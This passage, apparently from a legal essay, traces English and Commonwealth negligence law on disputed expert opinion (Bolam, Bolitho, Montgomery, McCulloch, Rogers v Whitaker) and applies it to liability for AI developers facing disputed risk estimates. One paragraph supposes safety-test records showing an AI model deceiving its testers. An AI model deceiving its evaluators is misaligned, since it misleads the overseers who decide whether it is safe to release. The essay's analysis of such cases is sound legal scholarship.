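The company should therefore take the precaution even if it thinks the second camp is four times as likely to be right. The weight the first camp needs to justify the precaution hardly depends on the second camp's exact figure, and would still be about 20 per cent if that figure were 1 in a billion. The precaution's effectiveness matters much more. If it removed only half the risk, the required weight would be about 40 per cent.

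By contrast, under the professional standard of *Jones v. Chidester* or the English *Bolam* test, a defendant to whom the rule applied could win by showing that the second camp had the required professional support. The court would not ask how large the loss might be, how little the precaution cost, or whether the first camp had a 20 or a 70 per cent chance of being right. Under the balancing approach, the second camp's support is a reason to lower the estimate of P, but it is not a complete defence. Balancing can also help a defendant. If the precaution cost $200 million, the company could reasonably refuse it even if everyone agreed with the first camp.

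The professional standard makes more sense where both options are dangerous to the same person. In *Remley v. Plummer*, the heart stimulant that some doctors wanted might have saved the patient or killed him. In this example, the second camp thinks the precaution is unnecessary but not harmful, so the company risks only money by taking it. English judges used similar reasoning in *Hucks v Cole* (1968) against a doctor even though other experts supported him.

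### Objections and replies

Nobody can measure how much weight each estimate deserves. A court that gave the higher estimate a weight of 15 per cent would clear the company in the example, and one that gave it 25 per cent would find the company negligent. The result also depends on the method of averaging. With equal weights, the ordinary average of the two estimates is about 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify the precaution. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for estimates this far apart, is 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify it.

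The ordinary average is easier to defend here. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall chance of the loss must be at least 1 in 500. A court need only decide whether the first camp's weight is above the threshold, not exactly what it is. If the precaution cost $1 million, the threshold would be about 1 per cent, and few judges would be more than 99 per cent sure that a group of competent researchers was wrong. Near the threshold the method gives little guidance, and the claimant, who has the burden of proof, should probably lose.

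The claimant must prove that a reasonable company would have taken the precaution, which can be true even if the first camp is probably wrong. This is a reply to another argument the company could make, that the claimant has to prove the first camp's estimate more likely than not. The shipowners in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* won without showing that a fire had been likely. But none of the five decisions applies this reasoning to rival expert estimates, and a court could refuse to act on an estimate it did not accept.

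Very large losses create a different problem, because a claimant could justify almost any precaution by describing a big enough catastrophe. If the possible loss were $100 trillion, even the second camp's chance of 1 in a million would give an expected loss of $100 million. Mason's threshold excludes fanciful risks, but it would not exclude one that competent researchers had supported with published evidence. Courts should not ignore the size of the loss either, since the High Court of Australia accepted in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Pty Ltd* (1994) that the degree of care required varies with the magnitude of the risk. Courts would do better to require stronger evidence for P the more the claim depends on it. When the expected loss comes almost entirely from a guess about a tiny probability, a court has good reason to distrust the result.

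Courts also rarely calculate. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that statistics for the probability were never available, and that such equations served at most to draw attention to the factor that mattered. In *Vairy v Wyong Shire Council* (2005), the High Court of Australia considered whether a council should have put up a warning sign at a rock platform near a popular surfing beach, where Vairy had been badly injured diving. Another diver had become quadriplegic there in 1978, but the council had about 27 kilometres of coast to look after and many places where people might dive. The court ruled for the council by four to three. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Kirby, two of the dissenters, wrote that no single formula can settle when a warning is necessary, and that comparing a sign's cost with the seriousness of the injury does not answer the question.

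Seven judges split over a warning sign, so numbers will not make a dispute about AI easy to decide. But the court can still use the calculation to identify which disagreement matters. In the example, the experts have to help the court decide whether a reasonable company could have been confident enough that the chance was below 1 in 500, and they can do that without agreeing on P.

Lastly, the cost of a precaution includes the value of what people give up. Gleeson and Kirby thought that a general ban on swimming at a beach could grossly interfere with the public's right to healthy recreation. If the precaution in the example also delayed a useful AI model, costing its users $200 million in lost benefits, B would rise to $220 million. The company could then refuse the precaution even on the first camp's estimate. This is a good argument against long delays, but a weak one against extra testing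 that costs money without delaying the release. The company would also need evidence for the $200 million, just as the claimant needs evidence for the risk.

English law may limit this argument. Hand's formula allows a large enough burden of precautions to excuse any risk, even a substantial one, but under Lord Reid's approach in *Bolton v Stone*, a cricket club that cannot play without substantial risk to its neighbours must stop, however much its members would miss the game.

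## The English test of a responsible body of opinion, from 1955 to 2023

In the 1950s, the House of Lords was deciding for itself what precautions were reasonable in cases about cricket balls and goggles, while judges hearing claims against doctors began to leave most of that decision to other doctors. The rule they use comes from a Scottish case and an English case two years later.

In *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), a hypodermic needle broke while a doctor was using it, and the injured patient objected to the trial judge's instructions to the jury about accepted practice. Lord President Clyde, Scotland's senior judge, saw "ample scope for genuine difference of opinion" in diagnosis and treatment. He held that a patient who complains of a departure from normal practice must prove three things: that a usual and normal practice exists, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no doctor of ordinary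 skill would have done the same if acting with ordinary care. Clyde considered the third crucial, and it means that a doctor who tries something unusual is not automatically liable when it goes wrong. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the doctor has to prove that a second school of thought exists.

### *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*

John Bolam, a London car salesman, had suffered from depression for more than a decade when he entered Friern Hospital as a voluntary patient in 1954. *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), a history published by the medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes his treatment there. A consultant recommended electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure that may relieve severe mental illness. Bolam signed a consent form, and the first session went well. At the second, a senior registrar gave him no anaesthetic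 or muscle relaxant. A nurse stood on each side in case he fell off the couch, but nobody held him down. The convulsions drove the heads of both his thigh bones through his pelvis.

Bolam sued the hospital's managers. He argued that the doctor should have given him a relaxant or restrained him, and should have warned him about the risk of fractures. The risk was small but well known, and six other patients at the same hospital had suffered fractures after the treatment.

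The experts disagreed about whether to use relaxants, restrain patients and warn them of the risks. A distinguished psychiatrist who testified for Bolam thought the lack of restraint "foolhardy" and said he always warned his patients. Other witnesses thought relaxants and anaesthetics could be dangerous, even fatal. Many doctors also believed that restraint could make fractures more likely, according to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. One consultant feared that explaining the risks in full might drive a patient away.

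Mr Justice McNair told the jury in 1957 to compare the doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession, rather than with the ordinary man on a Clapham omnibus, who has no medical skill. A doctor is not negligent, McNair said, if he follows a practice that is acceptable to "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", even if another body of opinion disagrees. But he said a doctor may not "obstinately and pig-headedly" continue with an old technique that substantially the whole of informed medical opinion has rejected, like a surgeon who does not believe in antiseptics.

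The jurors expressed their sympathy for Bolam and found for the hospital.

Relaxants and restraint carried dangers of their own, so the doctor had to choose between risks to the same patient. The worst a warning could do was lead Bolam to refuse the treatment. McNair nevertheless gave the jury the same test for all three complaints, and the highest UK court did not adopt a different test for warnings until 2015.

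### From a jury direction to a rule for judges

Nobody can know how the *Bolam* jury used McNair's direction. By the 1980s, judges sitting alone decided these cases, and a higher court could check from their reasons whether they had applied the test properly.

The House of Lords did so in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984). Two consultants had a patient who appeared to have tuberculosis but might have had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that needs early treatment. They operated to take a tissue sample without waiting for the result of a tuberculosis test. The operation damaged a nerve and paralysed one of the patient's vocal cords, a known risk even when surgeons perform the operation properly. The patient turned out to have tuberculosis. The trial judge preferred the evidence of the patient's expert, who thought the operation was wrong, and found the consultants negligent.

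Lord Scarman held that this was not a good enough reason. A judge may prefer one body of competent opinion to another, but cannot find negligence on that basis if experts whose views were "truthfully expressed, honestly held" approved of what the doctors did. The fact that the operation turned out to be unnecessary did not establish negligence either, if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision when the consultants made it.

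### Who counts as a responsible body

The supporting doctors must be competent in the field and genuinely hold the opinion. In *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014), Mr Justice Green gave guidance on judging the experts who speak for them. Competence comes from qualifications and experience, so a witness who retired ten years ago may know little about current conditions. Experts on the eccentric fringe are not respectable. A responsible expert avoids extreme positions and makes concessions when appropriate. Experts must also act in good faith, though a sincere opinion can still be a bad one. EWI's *Shally v Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust*, a note from an organisation for expert witnesses, reports that the High Court quoted Green's guidance in 2023 in a case about a man paralysed by spinal surgery.

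A responsible body of opinion has no minimum size. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), a patient had severe pain after spinal surgery. A spinal surgeon operated again to look for a compressed nerve, although neither his examination nor the imaging had clearly shown one. The patient argued that only a tiny and unrepresentative group of surgeons would have done this. There were about eleven spinal specialists in the group, in a country with a thousand or more orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons.

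According to Casemine's *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, the Court of Appeal held that a body's reputation and expertise make it responsible, whatever its size. The trial judge had found that the surgeon falsified his operation notes, but this did not defeat the defence, because other specialists had shown that the decision to operate was acceptable. The experts' honesty therefore matters more to the *Bolam* test than the defendant's.

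Eleven surgeons in a thousand is about 1 per cent, and a Pennsylvania court would probably not have called them a considerable number. But the percentage makes the group look more marginal than it was, because many of the thousand did little or no work of this kind and the eleven may have made up much of the specialty. Lawyers can make the same small group look mainstream or fringe by choosing whom to compare it with. They could do the same in an AI case, since alignment specialists are a small share of the people who build AI models.

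### What was on the slide

The test does not cover every disagreement between experts. In *Penney and Others v East Kent Health Authority* (decided in 1999 and reported in 2000), three women had negative cervical smear results but later developed cancer and had hysterectomies. The BMJ reported that the trial judge found the hospital's screeners negligent, although two expert witnesses for the health authority would not have expected routine screening to detect such abnormalities at the time.

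The Court of Appeal upheld the finding. It separated three questions: what was on each slide, what a careful screener would have seen there, and whether a competent screener could then have passed the slide as normal. The Independent's *Wednesday Law Report* (1999) explains that *Bolam* applied to the screeners' skill and judgement in deciding what to report, but not to what the slides showed. That was a question of fact, which the judge had to decide even though the experts disagreed.

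The Department of Health had backed the appeal because it feared that the ruling would require an accuracy that no screening programme could achieve. Dyer (1999) reported in *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* that the judges thought this fear unnecessarily alarmist.

Suppose researchers disagree about whether the records of an AI model's safety tests show the model deceiving its testers. Under *Penney*, a judge would have to decide what the records show, and could not clear the developer merely because some competent researchers had found no deception in them. Whether a competent developer could have released the model with such records is a question of acceptable practice. The two questions are hard to separate, though, because classifying an odd-looking cell, or an odd answer from a model, can take as much professional judgement as deciding what to do about it.

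### The duty to warn

In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), the House of Lords considered whether *Bolam* should also determine what doctors tell their patients. In 1974 the neurosurgeon Murray Falconer had operated on Mrs Sidaway's neck to relieve persistent pain, and the operation left her partly paralysed. The experts put the chance of damaging a nerve root or the spinal cord at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance of damaging the cord at less than 1 per cent. Falconer died before the trial, and the judge found that he had probably mentioned the risk to the nerve root but not the risk to the cord. Mrs Sidaway's own expert agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would have said no more.

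All five Lords rejected her claim, but they disagreed about the law. Lord Diplock applied *Bolam* to everything a doctor does for a patient. He suspected that judges treated warnings differently because, as highly educated people, they would want to know the risks themselves. He thought an unrequested warning could only deter a patient from an operation that the doctor believed to be in her interest. Lord Bridge, with whom Lord Keith agreed, also started from *Bolam*. But he thought a judge could find that some risks, such as a 10 per cent chance of a stroke, were so obviously important that no prudent doctor would fail to mention them.

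Lord Scarman, who had written the leading speech in *Maynard*, would not apply the test to warnings. He objected that it left "the determination of a legal duty to the judgment of doctors", although the patient had a right to decide what happened to her body. He would have asked whether a reasonable person in her position would have thought the risk significant. Sidaway lost even on his test, because she had not proved that this risk was significant enough. Scarman's argument was stronger than Diplock's. A patient who refuses an operation after an accurate warning has made a choice, and the warning is not harmful just because her doctor would have chosen differently.

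The UK Supreme Court adopted much the same view as Scarman in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), more than twenty years after Australia's High Court did so in *Rogers v Whitaker*. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, short and expecting a large baby. Diabetic women had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention this risk because she expected Montgomery to ask for a caesarean if told, and she thought caesareans were not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

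Montgomery won, so doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Doctors can use their medical skill to estimate how large a risk is, but not to decide whether a patient should be willing to run it.

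Professional opinion still determines which risks a doctor ought to know about. In *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), a woman sued over permanent pain that she developed after a hysterectomy in 2008. Her claim failed because gynaecologists did not understand that risk well enough at the time to have a duty to warn of it.

### *McCulloch* and the alternatives a doctor leaves out

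*Montgomery* did not settle who decides whether an alternative treatment is reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

Neil McCulloch, who was 39, went into a Scottish hospital in March 2012 with severe chest pains. Tests suggested pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and showed fluid in the sac. He went home, but returned two days later with similar pain. On 3 April a cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, visited him on the ward. He looked much better and told her he had no chest pain. She did not prescribe or mention an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain and the diagnosis was still unclear. He left hospital on 6 April and died the next day after fluid compressed his heart.

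At the trial of his family's claim, one cardiologist, Dr Flapan, testified that doctors usually give these drugs even to patients without pain, because reducing inflammation reduces the fluid. Another, Dr Bloomfield, saw no clear benefit in giving them to patients without pain, and considered McCulloch's stomach symptoms a reason for caution. No clinical trial had shown that the drugs affected the fluid. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical.

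The family accepted that *Bolam* determined which treatments Labinjoh should have known about. They argued that the court should decide which of those were reasonable, and that McCulloch had a right to hear about them. All five judges of the Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of doctors. If the doctor thinks only four of them are reasonable, and a responsible body agrees, she must discuss those four and their risks with the patient. She need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer them.

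The judges reasoned that choosing suitable treatments is a matter of medical skill, and that a doctor should not have to present options that she and a responsible body of colleagues consider unsuitable. They added that too much information can make it harder for a patient to decide, and that a doctor might protect herself by listing every treatment because she cannot predict which ones a court will later call reasonable.

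The family's lawyer replied that a patient cannot choose a treatment that nobody has told him about. This argument is hard to answer when the alternative is a familiar drug that Labinjoh could have explained in a few sentences. The court's worry about overloading patients is more convincing when there are six obscure options. The ruling probably made no difference to the McCullochs' claim, because the Scottish appeal court had seen no basis for finding that the drugs would have saved Mr McCulloch.

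### A profession that judges itself

Critics object that *Bolam* lets doctors decide what the law requires of doctors. MDDUS notes that, on a strict reading, a patient could never prove negligence if bad practice was the norm. *The Rise of "The Bolam Test"* (1995), in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, urged courts to take back control of the doctor's duty. Lord Woolf, who had presided over the *Penney* appeal, also criticised the courts' deference to doctors in a 2001 lecture. The proof of professional support can also be thin, as in *Gala*. In *McCulloch* it came from Bloomfield's evidence.

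The main defence of the test, as in America, is that judges are not competent to choose between specialists. Diplock said in *Sidaway* that a court must evaluate the expert evidence but should not act on a preference between two responsible bodies of opinion. He also feared that a stricter rule would discourage newer treatments, and he credited changes in medical practice with the near disappearance of smallpox and tuberculosis in countries with modern medicine.

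This is a good reason for judges not to choose between two serious bodies of opinion, but it does not show that the profession alone should decide which opinions are serious. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, judges have been able to reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, though they rarely do. The critics' case is strongest where a practice also benefits the people who follow it. Surgeons who said little about the risk of paralysis had fewer patients refuse their operations, whereas the doctors who disagreed about relaxant drugs in *Bolam* had little to gain either way.

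## When English judges reject expert practice as illogical, from 1968 on

The House of Lords decided in *Bolitho* that judges may reject illogical expert opinion. It relied on two earlier cases, one about a doctor and the other about a firm of solicitors.

### Penicillin and a dishonest solicitor

The doctor's case is *Hucks v Cole*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1968 but the medical law reports did not publish until 1993. A patient in a maternity ward had septic spots on her skin. Dr Cole, a general practitioner, knew they contained organisms that could cause puerperal fever, a dangerous infection after childbirth. He gave her a course of tetracycline, an antibiotic. The spots had not healed when the course ended, but he did not give her penicillin. She left the ward and developed septicaemia, an infection of the blood.

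Several distinguished doctors testified that they would not have given penicillin either. The trial judge still found Cole negligent, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Justice Sachs said that when doctors knowingly take a risk of grave danger, "however small the risk", a court must examine their reasons, particularly if the risk could have been avoided easily and cheaply. He said the support of other doctors carried great weight but was not conclusive. The court also had to check whether the doctors' reasons took account of well-known medical advances or came from "a residual adherence to out-of-date ideas".

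The solicitors' case, *Edward Wong Finance Co Ltd v Johnson Stokes and Master* (1984), reached the Privy Council from Hong Kong. To complete mortgages quickly, almost every law firm there had the lender's solicitors pay over the loan in return for a promise from the borrower's solicitors to deliver the signed documents later. A dishonest solicitor could take the money and disappear, and in this case one did. The Privy Council held the lender's solicitors liable because the risk was obvious and they could have guarded against it.

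In both cases the danger was serious and foreseeable, the precaution was easy to take, and nobody had a good reason for omitting it. In *Bolam*, by contrast, the precaution was to give relaxant drugs, which could themselves have killed the patient. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, points out that the experts in *Edward Wong* were lawyers, and judges probably feel more able to condemn lawyers' practices. Even so, the judges in *Hucks* condemned a medical practice on much the same grounds.

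### *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*

Patrick Bolitho was two when he entered St Bartholomew's Hospital in January 1984 with croup, a swelling of the airway. He went home but returned the next day with worse breathing. On the afternoon of 17 January he turned white and struggled for breath. The ward sister called Dr Janet Horn, the senior paediatric registrar, who said she would come but did not. At two o'clock Patrick had a second attack. Horn was in a clinic and asked a junior doctor to go, but according to PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997 (House of Lords)*, the junior doctor's pager was not working. Patrick seemed to recover quickly from both attacks. Half an hour after the second, his airway became blocked and his heart stopped. Staff revived him after about ten minutes, but he had severe brain damage and later died.

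The health authority admitted that Horn had been negligent in neither coming nor making sure that a deputy came. Patrick's mother still had to prove that a doctor's visit would have made a difference. Both sides agreed that it would have if the doctor had intubated him, putting a tube into his windpipe to keep it open. Horn testified that she would not have intubated him, and the trial judge, Mr Justice Hutchison, believed her. But a defendant cannot escape liability by saying that she would have committed a second breach anyway. The claim therefore depended on whether it would have been negligent for Horn not to intubate him.

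Five experts testified for the claim. They said that Patrick's breathing was steadily failing and that any competent doctor would have intubated him, after the second attack at the latest. Three experts testified for the hospital, led by Dr Dinwiddie, a consultant in children's respiratory diseases at Great Ormond Street. They said that the nurses' descriptions did not fit a child in steady decline. Hutchison said that as a layman he would have thought intubation the right course, but he did not think he could substitute his own view for that of medical experts. He dismissed the claim, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision by two to one.

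The House of Lords also dismissed the claim, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson, with whom the other four Lords agreed, explained that sincere support from distinguished experts is not always enough. The court must also be satisfied that their opinion has a logical basis. Under this logical-basis test, when a decision involves weighing risks against benefits, the judge must be satisfied that the experts considered both and "reached a defensible conclusion on the matter". If an opinion cannot withstand logical analysis, the judge may hold that it is not responsible, and it then does not protect the defendant.

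Browne-Wilkinson expected judges to use this power "very seldom". The fact that distinguished experts hold an opinion will usually show that it is reasonable, and a judge may reject it only if it "cannot be logically supported at all".

Browne-Wilkinson found Dinwiddie's opinion defensible mainly because intubation was dangerous. The doctors would have had to anaesthetise and ventilate a small child who had twice recovered by himself, and one witness described the procedure as a major undertaking that could itself kill. An expert could reasonably think that waiting was less dangerous. Browne-Wilkinson also noted that Hutchison, the trial judge, had found Dinwiddie impressive, and that Hutchison's doubts may only have repeated the arguments of the family's lawyer.

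*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that if Hutchison had followed the five experts who favoured intubation, he would have been choosing between witnesses, as judges do in every other kind of case, rather than making a medical judgment of his own. This is an argument against *Bolam* as a whole, since it would let a judge find negligence whenever one group of experts was more persuasive.

Jones (2002), an anaesthetist who became a barrister, considers the result medically illogical in *Case analysis* and thinks the court should have asked whether the hospital had a safe system for a child whose airway might close. Jones thinks Patrick belonged in intensive care with a doctor at hand. The danger of intubation was a good reason not to intubate early, but it didn't justify leaving him without a doctor nearby. A claim that the hospital should have kept a doctor nearby, a less burdensome precaution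 than intubation, would have been closer to *Hucks*, though his mother would still have had to prove that a doctor at the bedside could have acted in time.

### Why some opinions fail

Mulheron (2010), in *Trumping Bolam*, collected the decisions in which courts had tested expert support in this way and sorted them by the courts' reasons. Some experts had overlooked a clear precaution or had not weighed the risks of the defendant's conduct against its benefits. Others gave opinions that did not fit the facts, were internally inconsistent or applied the wrong legal standard. Public opinion mattered in the litigation over hospitals that had kept the organs of dead children without their parents' knowledge. Courts also considered limited resources and competing duties, which usually helped the defendant.

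In *Marriott v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1998), the court rejected an opinion that many people would think sensible. Days after Mr Marriott injured his head in a fall, he had headaches, felt lethargic and was not eating. His general practitioner left him at home and told his wife to telephone if he got worse. He had a blood clot inside his skull, which left him severely disabled. CMS's *Expert witness* reports that the doctor appealed against the finding of negligence, and that the court required a logical basis for the expert opinion supporting him. The court found none, because although the doctor's expert considered it reasonable to leave such a patient at home, the possible consequences were catastrophic and a hospital could easily have scanned him.

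In *Reynolds v North Tyneside Health Authority* (2002), staff did not internally examine a pregnant woman with complications because they feared infection, and her baby was starved of oxygen during the birth. Mulheron notes that the judge considered the risk of infection extremely small. The experts' reason for omitting the examination was far too weak to outweigh the danger to the baby. In *Penney*, the case about cervical smears, the clear precaution was to pass a slide as negative only if absolutely confident that it was normal.

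A judge who rejects an expert's opinion must do so fairly. In *Burne v A* (2006), a general practitioner spoke to the mother of a child who had a tube draining fluid from his brain. The doctor missed a blockage because he asked open questions rather than specific ones about headaches and vomiting. The trial judge thought the expert evidence supporting the doctor was illogical, but the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the experts to address that point. In *Glicksman v Redbridge Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001), the same court set aside a finding of negligence because the judge had not explained why the defence experts were wrong.

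### Why others survive

Judges usually accept expert support for a practice when the omitted precaution would have harmed someone or taken staff away from another emergency. In *French v Thames Valley Strategic Health Authority* (2005), the doctors had to balance a mother's interests against her baby's, and the judge found no breach. In another 2005 case, an obstetrician dealing with several emergencies did not reach one mother in time to prevent her baby's brain damage. The judge thought the obstetrician had been sensible and realistic.

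Experts may also disagree because one is more cautious than the other. In *Calver v Westwood Veterinary Group* (2000), a vet failed to notice that a mare had retained part of her placenta after a miscarriage. The trial judge found the vet negligent, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision because both experts' opinions were "clearly capable of logical support", even though one expert treated animals more defensively than the other.

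Mr Justice Green summarised these decisions in *C v North Cumbria* (2014). He called the logic of an expert's opinion "by far and away the most important consideration", ahead of the expert's good faith and reputation, in a passage that Mr Justice Stewart quoted in *Luc Jones v Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust* (2019). A judge should test whether the opinion is consistent with itself and with the rest of the evidence. Even an eminent expert may fail this test if they do not revise a pre-trial report when the facts turn out differently.

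Green nevertheless gave defence experts a considerable advantage. He accepted that the claimant's expert evidence was reasonable, but the claimant could win only if that evidence also put the defence evidence in "such an altogether negative light" that he should reject it.

### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

Judges used the power twice in 2025. In *Philipa Hodgson v Dr Daniel Hammond & Anor* (2025), a woman with abdominal pain, discharge and irregular bleeding saw Dr Hammond in August 2016. He noted that she might have a resolving pelvic infection. He examined her abdomen but not her pelvis. She had pelvic inflammatory disease, and surgeons later removed one of her fallopian tubes.

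Hammond's expert said that a responsible doctor could omit the pelvic examination because the infection was resolving. Mondaq's *Hobson v Hammond and another 2025* explains why Judge Melissa Clarke found this illogical. Both sides' experts had agreed that symptoms of the disease come and go, especially after antibiotics, so a patient who felt better had not necessarily recovered. There was little reason not to examine her, and untreated disease could cause severe complications. A second doctor, who had spoken to the patient by telephone, agreed under cross-examination that it was illogical not to arrange an examination. Clarke's decision did not depend on the logical-basis test, because she would have found Hammond negligent under *Bolam* alone.

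In *Sylvan Ebanks-Blake v Professor James Calder* (2025), the defendant was a leading surgeon. Ebanks-Blake, a striker for Wolverhampton Wanderers, broke a bone in his lower leg in 2013. Calder repaired the fracture and also operated on the ankle joint, which had been stiff but free of pain since an injury in 2005. He removed scar tissue and loose cartilage, then performed microfracture, which involves making tiny holes in the exposed bone to encourage new cartilage to grow. The ankle was painful from then on.

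The defence expert, Professor Ribbans, was another eminent surgeon who treated elite athletes. He wrote his report without looking at the scans, relying on Calder's account of them, and did not mention research showing that microfracture works less well on large areas of damage. Mrs Justice Lambert found that his enthusiasm for the procedure and respect for Calder had clouded his judgement. She held that operating on the joint was "neither reasonable nor logical".

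The figures did not obviously support Lambert's conclusion. Ribbans put the chance that microfracture would fail to get Ebanks-Blake back to elite football at 33 per cent, and the chance that treatment without surgery would succeed at 45 to 55 per cent, though he added that the second estimate ignored some features of the injury. On these figures surgery was more likely to succeed, but a player who waited could still have the operation later. If it then still had a 67 per cent chance of success, waiting first would give him about an 83 per cent chance overall, leaving aside the time lost. Lambert did not make this calculation, but she did compare operating immediately with waiting to see whether the ankle became painful. She also relied on a 2018 expert consensus that doctors should try other treatment before microfracture, having accepted that specialists already thought so in 2013.

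Her decision also limits how much an expert can help a defendant after the event. Ribbans offered several reasons for the operation that Calder had not considered at the time. As 7BR's *Ebanks-Blake v Professor James Calder [2025] EWHC 3327 (KB)* (2025) explains, these did not help Calder's defence, because the court looks at what the defendant knew or should have known, and what he actually thought. In *De Freitas*, by contrast, other specialists' support cleared a surgeon who had falsified his notes. Talalay (2026), in *Three lessons from ex-footballer's successful clinical negligence claim*, regards *Ebanks-Blake* as a forceful reminder of *Bolitho*, but concedes that the lesson is weaker because Ribbans had relied on Calder's version of the facts.

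Defendants continued to win when their experts explained themselves well. In *Tarrant v Monkhouse*, a patient suffered a serious leak after weight-loss surgery. The surgeon had used a balloon to widen what he believed was a narrowing, and his expert argued that a scan had shown one. According to Clyde & Co's *Determining Reliability in Clinical Negligence Litigation* (2025), the judge praised the expert's careful explanation of the terms doctors use for narrowing and dismissed the claim in October 2025.

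*LXLP v St George's University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026) also concerned penicillin. The hospital's guidance conflicted with national guidance, which did not support giving the drug before labour merely because a woman carried group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can infect babies. Exchange Chambers' *The Causation Trap in Clinical Negligence* reports that the judge treated the local guidance only as evidence and accepted that the defence opinion withstood logical analysis. The defence experts could cite national guidance, whereas the experts in *Hucks* had no good reason for withholding penicillin.

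Barristers and law firms are more likely to write about cases in which experts fail than about routine defence wins, so the two rejections in 2025 do not prove that judges have become bolder.

### Illogical or merely unreasonable?

Browne-Wilkinson's speech supports two readings of "illogical". On the narrow reading, an opinion is illogical only if it contradicts itself or the established facts, or fails to consider an important risk. His remark about opinions that "cannot be logically supported at all" fits this reading. Lord Justice Dillon, in the Court of Appeal in *Bolitho*, had compared the test with the rule that lets judges overturn a public authority's decision only when no reasonable authority could have made it. In *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1995), the Court of Appeal disapproved of the comparison as likely to confuse.

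On the broad reading, an opinion is illogical if the judge thinks it strikes an unreasonable balance between risk and precaution. The requirement of a "defensible conclusion" supports this reading, as does Lord Justice Farquharson's view in the Court of Appeal that a judge must decide whether a practice puts patients unnecessarily at risk. Parklane Plowden's *Bolitho Arguments The devil is in the expert evidence* describes a decision in which "acting reasonably" meant the same as having a logical basis.

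The narrow reading does not explain the results. The expert in *Marriott* did not contradict himself by saying that a patient could stay at home with his wife watching him, but the court thought the expert had accepted too great a risk to avoid a simple hospital visit. Under *Calver*, however, a judge cannot reject an opinion merely because it is less cautious than another. In practice the judge has to identify a particular mistake, such as a false assumption or a grossly lopsided weighing of risks and benefits, and must normally rely on other experts to show that it is a mistake.

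The choice between the narrow and broad readings matters most when nobody has good evidence. In the earlier example, one group of experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million. On the narrow reading, a judge would accept their opinion if they could explain it coherently. The less anyone has studied the danger, the harder it is to contradict the experts, so a profession could protect itself by not investigating. On the broad reading, a judge could ask how they can defend so small a number with so little data, and might reject their opinion because the precaution was cheap.

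The broad reading has drawbacks too. Thin evidence also weakens the more worried experts' estimates, so a judge who fills the gap may only be applying a personal attitude to risk. Defendants would then find it hard to know in advance what the law requires. After *Penney*, Insurance Times reported a law firm's complaint that professionals were increasingly unable to identify the standards they had to meet.

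Thin evidence usually helps the defendant at present, as it did in *McCulloch*, because claimants have the burden of proof.

Claimants do better when the defendant could easily have obtained the missing evidence. Clarke thought Hammond should have done the examination that would have shown whether his patient was still ill. In *Hanson v Airedale Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a hospital did not urgently request the result of a blood test that would have settled the diagnosis, and the patient's heart stopped. The judge in *Mellor v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust* (2004) thought the benefits of scanning a patient whom the hospital had sent home overwhelmingly outweighed the risks. If the same test applied to AI developers, a company's experts could not safely rely on a lack of evidence that its model was dangerous when an affordable evaluation before release would have provided that evidence.

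## Commonwealth courts and statutes that changed the English test, 1983 to 2022

In 1983, fourteen years before *Bolitho*, a South Australian court held that judges may overrule a profession's practice. In *F v R*, a woman asked her gynaecologist to sterilise her by tubal ligation, which blocks the fallopian tubes. The doctor did not mention the risk of failure, which was less than 1 per cent. Her tubes rejoined and she became pregnant. A judge awarded her $10,250, but the Full Court reversed the decision because a careful doctor would not have volunteered so small a risk to a patient who had not asked.

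Chief Justice King reached that result without deferring to doctors. He thought professions sometimes adopt unreasonable practices, and that doctors may get used to withholding information because it suits them. For him, the question was whether the defendant had taken reasonable care, and "the duty of deciding it cannot be delegated to any profession".

### *Rogers v Whitaker*

Maree Whitaker had been almost totally blind in her right eye since she injured it at age nine. In 1984 an eye surgeon, Christopher Rogers, told her that an operation would improve its appearance and probably restore significant sight. He operated competently, but the right eye was no better afterwards. Whitaker then developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the uninjured eye, and lost all sight in her left eye. The chance of this complication was about 1 in 14,000, or slightly more for someone with her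 history. Rogers had not warned her of it, and the trial judge awarded her $808,564.38.

Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether someone could cover her good eye to protect it, but she never asked whether surgery on one eye could affect the other. Some reputable doctors testified that they would have warned her of that risk. Equally reputable doctors testified that they would have mentioned it only if she had asked that exact question. Their evidence would probably have cleared Rogers under *Bolam*.

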